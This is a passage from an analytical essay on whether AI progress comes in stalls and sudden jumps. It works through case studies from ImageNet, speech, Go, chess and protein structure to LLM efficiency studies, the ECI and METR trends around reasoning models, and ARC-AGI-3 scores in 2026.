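| Cut from the year before | – | 9% | 36% | 29% | 43% | 47% |

The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 the next year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

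But cutting errors from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%, so percentage points are a poor unit. On a logarithmic scale, the first year's improvement is ln(28.2/25.8), or 0.089, and the second year's is ln(25.8/16.4), or 0.453. At the first year's rate, the second year's improvement would have taken 5.1 years, which puts AlexNet 4.1 years ahead. Measured by the reciprocal of the error rate, AlexNet is 5.7 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same three results, rounded to 3, 4 and 6 years, and concludes that AlexNet fell short of a ten-year discontinuity.

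All three numbers depend on a single year's change, and the organisers altered the categories in both 2011 and 2012. The older methods' results give a second estimate. Their best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's 9.8-point lead equals about 10 years of progress, or 13 years on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal one. These estimates put AlexNet between 3 and 17 years ahead of the trend, so we can't tell whether it passed the ten-year bar.

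The contest had no long stall before AlexNet, so AlexNet's gain put it ahead of the earlier trend. The error rate then fell much further over the next three years, to 3.57% in 2015. If it had kept falling by 9% a year, it would have been about 18% in 2015 and wouldn't have reached 3.57% until 2033. Four years of deep learning therefore brought as much progress as 22 years at the old rate, and it came in several large steps.

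The first result took little time to have its full effect. In February 2015, less than two and a half years after AlexNet, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for a trained person. The paper adds that this doesn't mean machines see better than people in general. The contest includes 120 breeds of dog, which are easier for a program to tell apart than for a person.

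### Speech recognition

Progress in speech recognition stalled for a long period before deep networks returned it to its old trend. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report that programs got 43% of words wrong in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004 on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, though the 2004 figure comes from a different evaluation. They describe 2004 as the height of the older technology, which modelled speech sounds as mixtures of bell curves.

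Researchers in Toronto got good results from deep networks on a small speech task in 2009. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that a deep network made about a third fewer errors on telephone calls than a conventional system. Errors had fallen by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2004. At that rate, a one-third cut would take nearly seven years, which is about how long it had been since IBM's 2004 result.

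The match is just as close in 2015. Falling 6% a year from 15.2% in 2004, the error rate would have reached 7.9% by 2015, and IBM's system that year had an error rate of 8.0%. But progress had been much faster in the late 1990s. At the average rate for 1995 to 2004, the error rate would have fallen to 4.3% by 2015, so speech recognition had still not caught up with that earlier trend.

Saon and colleagues expected programs to match human accuracy "within the next decade". A year later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). That result was about four years ahead of the 2000–2004 trend. IBM researchers disputed the comparison in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), finding that expert transcribers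 who were asked to work carefully made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported for humans. It took about seven years to get from the first promising result to close to human accuracy.

### Machine translation

The University of Edinburgh entered several kinds of system in an annual translation contest. BLEU, the usual measure, scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation. From English to German, the best score among Edinburgh's older types of system rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.1 in 2016, or 0.6 points a year. Its neural system scored 24.7 in 2016, a lead of 2.6 points, equal to a little over four years of gains at that rate.

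A neural system from Montreal had scored only 18.9 the year before. So a weaker version of the new method existed, as Christiano would predict, but it was worse than existing systems. Neural translation then went from three points behind to almost three points ahead in a year. Someone tracking only the best score would have had no warning. But the first systems to translate whole sentences with a neural network appeared in 2014, so tracking neural translation separately would have given about two years' warning.

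Neural translation went from first results to general use in two years. Google began replacing its older translation system with a neural one in late 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors on several language pairs.

### Go and chess

Go programs stalled for lack of a new idea. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power made little difference to them from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs could use it to look more moves ahead, but Go programs couldn't use it well until a new kind of tree search was introduced in 2006. Assuming the usual doubling every two years, processors had become about eight times as powerful over that period, so there was a small compute overhang, meaning available processing power that Go programs had not been able to use well.

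The site converts games against people to a common scale, where one grade equals one handicap stone. The table shows four well-known results on that scale.

| Date | Program | Result | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | Handtalk | Mixed results against strong amateurs who gave it 11 stones | 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Beat an 8-dan professional with 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat a 9-dan professional with 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
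| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat the 9-dan professional Lee Sedol 4–1 with no handicap | At least 9 dan |

Go programs gained about 0.5 stones a year up to 2008 and 1.2 stones a year from then until 2013. A new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, more than doubled the pace, but these results show no single large jump. From Crazy Stone to AlphaGo, programs again gained about 1.2 stones a year.

That is surprising, given that Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo as an example of a broken trend. Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo made up for a pause in progress just before it. In 2014 the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals. AlphaGo may also have been stronger than 9 dan. If it was two stones stronger, it was nearly two years ahead of the trend, which fits Christiano's estimate of a few years. The evidence is weak, since three of the four ratings come from one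 to three games each.

Computing resources also increased. According to computer-go.info, programs at a 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its October 2015 match. This fits Christiano's point that a large laboratory had entered the field.

Chess had no comparable stall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top-rated program of 1984 a score of 1631 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the top program at 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. Ratings rose by 58 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year after that. AI Impacts measured a jump in 2007 equal to just over five years of progress, but by 2020 chess programs were almost three years behind the trend from before the jump.

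Better hardware helped throughout. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran older and newer versions of one leading program with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Many small improvements in both produced fairly steady progress.

### Protein structure

In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and one that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, which resemble none with a known structure, the winning team's typical score stayed between about 30 and 40 for ten years. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it from about 40 in 2016 to just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020.

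In this case, a stall did end in a large overshoot. Progress had been so slow that converting these steps to years is almost meaningless. Even if we generously assume an old rate of one point a year, the first step equaled about 18 years of progress and the second nearly 30.

AlphaFold also had existing data to train on. Biologists had spent half a century determining some 170,000 protein structures, at great expense, and put them in a public database. DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, three years after its first CASP entry.

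### The cases compared

In the table, the time to full effect runs from the new method's first notable result on the task until the method came close to expert performance or went into general use. The step is the improvement divided by the earlier yearly rate of improvement, without subtracting any time that passed.

| Task and new method | Flat period before | Step, in years of earlier progress | Outcome | First result to full effect |
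|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, deep networks | Up to 7 years | About 7 | Catch-up, then a small overshoot | 7 years (2009–2016) |
| ImageNet, deep networks | 1 year at most | 4 to 7, or up to 17 against the older methods' trend | Overshoot | 2.4 years (2012–2015) |
| Translation, neural networks | None, but slow progress | About 4 | Handover with a small overshoot | 2 years (2014–2016) |
| Go, tree search | About 6 years | No single large step | Faster trend | 7 years to strong amateur level (2006–2013) |
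| Go, deep networks | About 2 years | About 3, perhaps 5 | Catch-up or small overshoot | 2.5 years (2014–2017) |
| Chess, gradual improvement | None | Just over 5 (2007) | Old trend, roughly | No single new method |
| Protein structure, deep networks | About 10 years | About 18, then nearly 30 | Large overshoot | 3 years (2018–2021) |

Only protein structure clearly fits the pattern of a long stall followed by a jump far above the old trend. Speech fits a stall followed by a catch-up. Translation, chess and the second change in Go are close to a handover. ImageNet jumped after hardly any wait, while the first change in Go followed a wait but brought hardly any jump. Seven cases are far too few to estimate odds from, but they show that either a wait or a jump can occur without the other.

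Four of the six new methods took full effect within about three years. These times look short partly because of the starting dates chosen. A convolutional network, the type AlexNet used, was reading handwritten digits in 1989, 26 years before deep learning matched a trained person on ImageNet.

### Crossing the human range

Greenblatt argued against Byrnes that programs took years to get from ordinary human play to the best, and he is right about games as a whole. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human, according to AI Impacts, though its figure for the earliest program is shaky. Go took more than 30 years (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), as did English draughts (AI Impacts, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to reach the level of a top professional (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI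 to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

Programs crossed the range of human performance much faster in image labelling. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people, including its own researchers, tried the task and had a median accuracy of 81%. Programs passed that level in 2012 and trained human level in 2015. Five people is a small sample, but even if the median were far off, the crossing would still have taken much less time than in chess.

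Byrnes's claim concerns what happens once a system is already impressive, so the whole range from beginner to champion may also be the wrong distance to measure. In chess, a professional starts at a rating of around 2200, and the best human rating in 2006 was 2851. At 58 points a year, programs took about 11 years to cover that range. In Go, programs went from strong amateur level in 2013 to beating the top-ranked player in May 2017, a little over four years.

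The time a field takes also differs from the time a new method takes. Go programmers began to use deep networks in late 2014, and a program using them beat the best player in the world two and a half years later. Five months after that, DeepMind had a new version that beat the winning one in 89 games out of 100. Greenblatt's decades include the time during which earlier methods were improving. If a new AI paradigm arrives when LLMs are already strong, two or three years may be a better guide than thirty.

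Go, however, offers little support for Byrnes's gaming-card scenario. AlphaGo needed a large company's hardware, and Go programs became more efficient only later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the roboticist Eric Jang says that by 2020 an open-source program called KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Measured from 2017, that is about 3.4-fold a year, close to the rate that would remove Greenblatt's thousandfold inefficiency in about six years.

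Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, suggests why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than game programs did. Doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. She very roughly estimates, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. At that rate, going from professional to champion would take about two doublings instead of 11 to 22. The estimate combines several uncertain correlations, so it shows little more than that a fast crossing is possible.

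### The two AI winters

None of these stalls stopped AI as a whole. The usual examples of stalls across the whole field are the AI winters, two periods when funders gave up on much of it.

The first stall lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast for the limited computers of the time. American agencies had already stopped nearly all their support for machine translation after a committee advising the US government reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led Britain to confine AI research to a few universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for open-ended work in the 1960s but now wanted practical results, and it cancelled a speech project worth about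 $3 million a year.

Expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules taken from specialists, brought this winter to an end. One of them checked computer orders and saved Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan announced a huge national computing project in 1981, and American and British funders responded with their own programmes.

The second winter began in 1987 and lasted until about 1993, or longer by some accounts. Expert systems failed on cases their rules did not cover, and thousands of interacting rules were expensive to keep up to date. The market for special computers to run these systems, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed when ordinary workstations became as fast for less money. DARPA cut its AI spending again. No single discovery ended this winter. Researchers moved to statistical methods, often avoiding the name "artificial intelligence",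 and cheaper computers gradually made those methods useful.

Together the winters take up about 12 of the 56 years between the field's founding in 1956 and AlexNet. But low funding and low expectations are not the same as a stall in achievable performance. Chess programs kept improving through the second winter, and researchers built the first practical convolutional networks during it. Backpropagation had become popular the year before that winter began. Nobody kept an index of AI performance in those decades, so we can't say how far overall progress slowed. Neither winter ended in anything like an overshoot. Progress picked up over several years, and much of the excitement about expert systems turned out to be mistaken.

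### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Neural networks stalled the longest. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that learns from experience. According to *Transformer*, the *New York Times* expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer can't learn some simple rules, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers could represent such rules, but no way to train them was widely known. By 1971 most of the field had turned to programs that followed hand-written rules.

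The missing idea was backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying calculation in 1970, but it became popular for neural networks only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. So for the first 17 of the 43 years from 1969 to AlexNet, the main obstacle was that the idea was missing, or that people hadn't noticed it already existed.

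Most of the other 26 years seem to have been spent waiting for faster computers and more data. AlexNet trained for about six days on two graphics cards. If computing power doubled every two years, a comparable machine in 1989 would have been about 2,900 times slower and taken 48 years to train it. At that rate, a researcher willing to wait three months could have trained it in about 2004. But ImageNet didn't exist until 2009, and no earlier collection of labelled photographs was nearly as large.

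Smaller ideas mattered too. AlexNet used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In the related contest for finding objects in images, Russakovsky and colleagues partly separated the effect of new ideas from the effect of more data. More training data raised one team's score from 22.6 to 26.3, and a year of better methods then raised it to 32.0. This comparison covers only one team over one year, but it suggests that ideas still contributed at least as much as data after the breakthrough.

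Roughly two-fifths of the 43 years can be attributed to ideas and three-fifths to computers and data. The division can't be exact, because researchers with faster computers might have found the ideas sooner. The sceptic who argued with Byrnes used the 41 years from backpropagation to AlexNet as evidence that paradigms develop slowly. But most of that time was spent waiting for hardware and data, and a new method today wouldn't have to wait for the same things.

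### Stalls that no discovery ended

People remember the tasks in the table because each eventually had a success. A list of famous breakthroughs includes only stalls that ended, so it makes stalls look shorter than they are.

Suppose that stalls last 20 years on average and end at random, and that we watch 100 of them for ten years. About 39 will end in that time, after an average of 4.6 years. Someone who studied only those 39 would estimate the average stall at less than a quarter of its true length. Dividing the total years observed across all 100 stalls, including the unfinished ones, by the number that ended corrects the error and gives about 20 years.

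The four stalls in the table that lasted two years or more add up to about 25 years, an average of just over six. Expert systems stalled in about 1987, and by 2020 nobody had found the idea that would make them general. Including this one unresolved stall adds 33 years, for a total of 58 years of waiting for four discoveries. That is more than 14 years per discovery, over twice the original estimate.

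Like expert systems, two other AI projects fell short of their goals. In 1984, researchers on the Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, but decades of work and millions of entries did not produce general intelligence. Japan's national project closed in the early 1990s without building the reasoning machines it was meant to produce.

Expert systems never recovered, but other methods took over much of their work, such as reading medical images. These failures are therefore good evidence that a stalled method may never revive, but weaker evidence that progress on a task will stay stalled. Conversation and common-sense reasoning are better examples of stalled tasks. People had worked on both since the 1960s or earlier, and AI was still far from human level at either when the first large language models appeared.

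The sample is also biased toward large steps, since histories rarely cover years when a new method made little difference. It consists mostly of games and contests with clear scores, where researchers could tell at once that a method worked.

### From single tasks to AI as a whole

Deep learning brought large gains to speech, vision, Go, translation and protein structure, but they were spread over about a decade. Each field needed its own data, its own network design and people who knew the problem. Grace argued in 2015 that if many narrow skills each crossed the human range gradually and at different times, general ability wouldn't change suddenly.

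A simple calculation supports her claim. Say an index of overall AI progress averages five tasks, each of which normally makes one year of progress a year. Over ten years, each task also gets one jump worth five extra years, and the jumps come two years apart. Because the index is an average, each jump moves it ahead by only one extra year. The index makes 15 years of progress over the decade, which is 50% faster than before, but no single jump meets even Greenblatt's two-year threshold.

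If all five jumps came together, the index would jump ahead by five years. Deep learning could not produce them together because a network trained to recognise speech could not play Go, and engineers had to start again for each task. Byrnes expects his new method to learn unfamiliar skills by itself, as a person does, which would remove most of the delay between one field and the next. Nothing in AI before LLMs worked that way, so this record can't show how large a jump such a method would cause.

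## What language models show, 2017 to 2026

Unlike those single-task networks, an LLM can do many tasks. Researchers have also measured the progress of LLMs more closely than AI progress in any earlier period. They have estimated how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance and how fast the best scores have risen.

### Many small ideas or a few big ones

By 2023, a developer could reach a given accuracy at predicting text with about 1/22,000 of the computation that 2012 methods would have needed, according to an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The estimate implies that training efficiency doubled about every eight months. Such a steady rate suggests a steady supply of inventions. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify those inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

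The researchers began with ablations, in which they put an older part back into a modern model and measured how much more computation the model then needed. They tested a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.87 times |
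| Rotary encoding, a way of marking word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for how fast the model learns | Under 1.05 times |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes since 2017 gives a 3.43-fold improvement, but reversing all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

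All the changes tested at this small scale, including the transformer itself, produced a combined gain of less than 10-fold. For some changes that were too hard to test, the study used published estimates: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into pieces. The total was about 76-fold, nearly 300 times too small to explain the overall gain.

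### The transformer's growing advantage

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale-dependent improvements, which save more computation in larger training runs. The most important was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case, the prediction error L fell toward a minimum of about 1.9 as the computation C increased:

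L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer like the 2017 original, so the transformer's error falls faster as runs get larger. Setting the two errors equal shows that an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match a transformer trained with computation C. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of these two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The table gives the advantage implied by the fitted curves.

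| Operations in the transformer's training run | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation an LSTM would need to match it | 6 times as much | 29 times | 280 times | 1,300 times |

These figures assume that developers divide the computation well between a larger model and more text, which they didn't do at first. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for this that favoured very large models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that smaller models trained on more text did better. The mistake made little difference in small runs, but by 2023 correcting it was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much computation.

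At the scale of 2023 training runs, the paper attributes a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to all the other changes. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold; 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. The abstract gives a higher total, 6,930. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, together account for 88%.

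The total is very uncertain. The largest transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and training one took perhaps 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 65,000 times fewer than the runs the estimate covers. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if someone tuned them as carefully as developers have tuned transformers. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the range the paper tests.

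### How one discovery can look like steady progress

Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017, made no further improvements to their methods, and used 5 times as much computation each year as the year before. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have grown by about 70% a year, or 24-fold in six years. Someone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would conclude that researchers were making discoveries at a steady pace, although they had made only one.

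The measured rate of growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It didn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale. A smooth efficiency trend is therefore weak evidence that new ideas arrive regularly, since it could continue for years after the last important discovery if laboratories kept buying chips to train larger models.

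Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 and based on an earlier version of the MIT results, estimates how much of the trend came from those chips. From 2017 to 2025, training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the scale developers actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the transformer.

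The advantage of mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale, according to the notes. One study cited there estimated the advantage at 7-fold for runs of 10²² operations, and another estimated it at 20-fold for runs of only 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the advantage grows with scale. If it does, even less of the progress came from improvements that work equally well in small runs.

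A discovery whose benefit grows with scale also causes a larger jump if it is found later, when more computation is available. The transformer multiplied effective compute by about 91 at the scale of 2017, according to the estimate that Forethought cites. At the recent growth rate of 15-fold a year, that equals about 1.7 years of progress, just short of Greenblatt's two-year threshold for a huge jump. If researchers had found the transformer only in 2023, when computers were much larger, the immediate gain would have been about 1,300-fold, or 2.6 years of progress.

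Such a delay may be hard to prolong, though. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. But more computing power makes a method easier to recognise only after someone has thought of it and tried it.

### What the efficiency figures leave out

Byrnes also thinks there has been one very important change in LLM training methods and many minor ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

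That is far below the improvement in efficiency of about 4-fold a year that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025. Byrnes argues that this rate, even allowing for slower progress earlier, implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and he suspects that some of it is double-counted. For example, suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, the connections between them cause delays, and the figure drops to 40%. If engineers then get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, even though it has only kept its old efficiency while using more chips.

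To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips, and 8 from better training text. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained an LLM.

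In Byrnes's breakdown, data contributed the most. Companies now pay experts to write training material and use their largest models to produce examples for smaller ones. This work involves many small improvements, and the MIT ablations didn't test it. Byrnes also lists changes that a measure of efficiency hardly captures, such as techniques that let a model read much longer documents, training on human feedback, and RLVR.

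A few discoveries account for most of the gain in predicting text, but it is less clear that they account for most of the gain in usefulness, which depends more on better data and later training stages. Byrnes is mainly interested in whether a future method would improve quickly or over many years, and he concedes that LLMs are not strong evidence for the sudden takeoff he expects.

RLVR is the best recent candidate for a large discovery. Forethought thinks it was probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. It seems to work badly below a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it. RLVR's effect on test scores is easier to see, but nobody has measured how its advantage changes with computation, as the MIT team did for the transformer.

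### The record score before and after o1

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many tests into one scale, so it can compare models even after older tests become too easy. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December.

The table combines three editions of the index. Scores up to September 2024 are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and scores from December 2024 to April 2026 are from a later Epoch AI page on how long GPT-4 led the index. The last score is from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

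| Date | Model with the record score | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 28 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 24 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 16 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 16 |

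The record rose by about 3 points a year from March 2023 to June 2024, by 26 a year over the next six months, and by 14 a year from then until September 2026. At first sight, this is a short stall, then a jump, then a faster trend.

The stall was mild. Progress slowed to a little less than half its pace in the year before GPT-4 and stayed slow for 15 months. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days of that time, longer than any model since. But the older scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 is 114.6 to 132.7, so the true gain over those 15 months could have been zero or much more than 4 points.

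The size of the speedup also depends on the edition of the scores, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. The score for o1 barely changed, from 142.3 in one edition to 142.7 in the next. But the earlier edition also gives Gemini 1.5 Pro, from May 2024, a score of 132.3. With that edition's scores, the record rose by 5.5 points a year up to Gemini and by about 18 a year from Gemini to o1, so the second rate is three times the first instead of eight times. In the later edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the lead in June.

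### Whether GPT-4 was ahead of its time

Progress after March 2023 might look slow only because GPT-4 arrived early. If OpenAI got ahead of the trend with GPT-4, its competitors would have needed time to match it, and the best results would have barely improved in the meantime.

A straight line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 5 points a year. GPT-4 is 2.2 points above the line, or about five months ahead, which explains part of the slow period. But even on this smoother trend, progress was five times as fast in the second half of 2024 as before.

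The size of the jump depends on which earlier rate of progress we compare it with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are 12.7 points and half a year apart. In the last column below, we subtract that half-year, as AI Impacts does when it measures discontinuities.

| Earlier trend used for comparison | Points a year | Years of progress in the 12.7 points | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
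| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI's fitted line up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On any of these trends, the gain is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though it may reach Greenblatt's two-year threshold. It came in two steps of about 6 points each, three months apart.

Part of it was probably catch-up. If the record had risen by 8.3 points a year from GPT-3.5 onward, it would have reached 141.6 by December 2024, and o1 scored about a point more. On that reading, progress fell behind for over a year, reasoning models brought it back to the old trend with o1, and growth after o1 was faster than that trend.

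Models without this kind of reasoning also improved. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.2, which was 7.2 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months earlier, or about 10 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining computation. At 15-fold growth a year, that would be about ten months of progress. This was a large gain for one new training stage, but much smaller than the gain from the transformer.

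### A second measure of the same years

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It uses these times to estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In Epoch AI's table of METR's estimates up to late 2025, that length rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 39 for o1 and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5.

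| Period | ECI, points a year | METR task length, doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 26 | 5.5 months |
| After o1 | 14 (to September 2026) | 3.9 months (to November 2025) |

On METR's measure there was hardly a stall. Task length doubled about every 6.5 months between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4, and then every 8.5 months. Progress was faster after o1 than in the months before it, but there was no clear jump at o1 itself. Both measures show a faster trend from some time in 2024. METR's estimates for individual models are rough, and the range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about twenty.

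The two measures could share a bias because both rely heavily on programming, and developers choose which skills to train partly by looking at tests like these. A point on the ECI also has no fixed practical meaning, so a 10-point gain at 120 may not be as useful as one at 150.

### When progress sped up, and where

Epoch AI dates the change on the ECI to April 2024, when the average gain rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. That is five months before o1-preview, which seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, but the date may be too early. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that have to meet, so the fit can't represent a jump. If scores did jump in late 2024, the best such fit would start the steeper line too early. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that a single turning point is a simplification, since a real acceleration might be more gradual.

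Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for jumps in its analysis of four measures: the ECI, METR's task length on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later scores, mainly up to six months ahead. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several that steepen over time.

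Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. But it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

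The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, the checkable tasks that suit RLVR best. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that is harder to check. Epoch AI also warns that laboratories did more reinforcement learning, let models write out long chains of reasoning, and used more computation for each answer, all at about the same time. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

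Record scores have shown no sign of another stall since 2024. According to the Epoch AI page on GPT-4's lead, 17 models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks. Some led by less than the margin of error, so seven weeks slightly underestimates the time between real improvements. Even so, no model after GPT-4 led for as long as 100 days.

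### A sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, so the test seems a good way to detect the kind of learning that critics think LLMs can't do.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to a revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games, which the foundation treats as the basis for fair comparisons.

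No publicly known new method explains the rise. Models from two competing companies both improved greatly within a few months, which would be surprising if one company had made a secret discovery. The games have clear goals that a program can check, so developers may have used existing forms of reinforcement learning on similar games. This is a guess, because neither company has published its full training methods.

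GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. Better software around the same model can therefore raise this score by 37 percentage points without a new learning algorithm.

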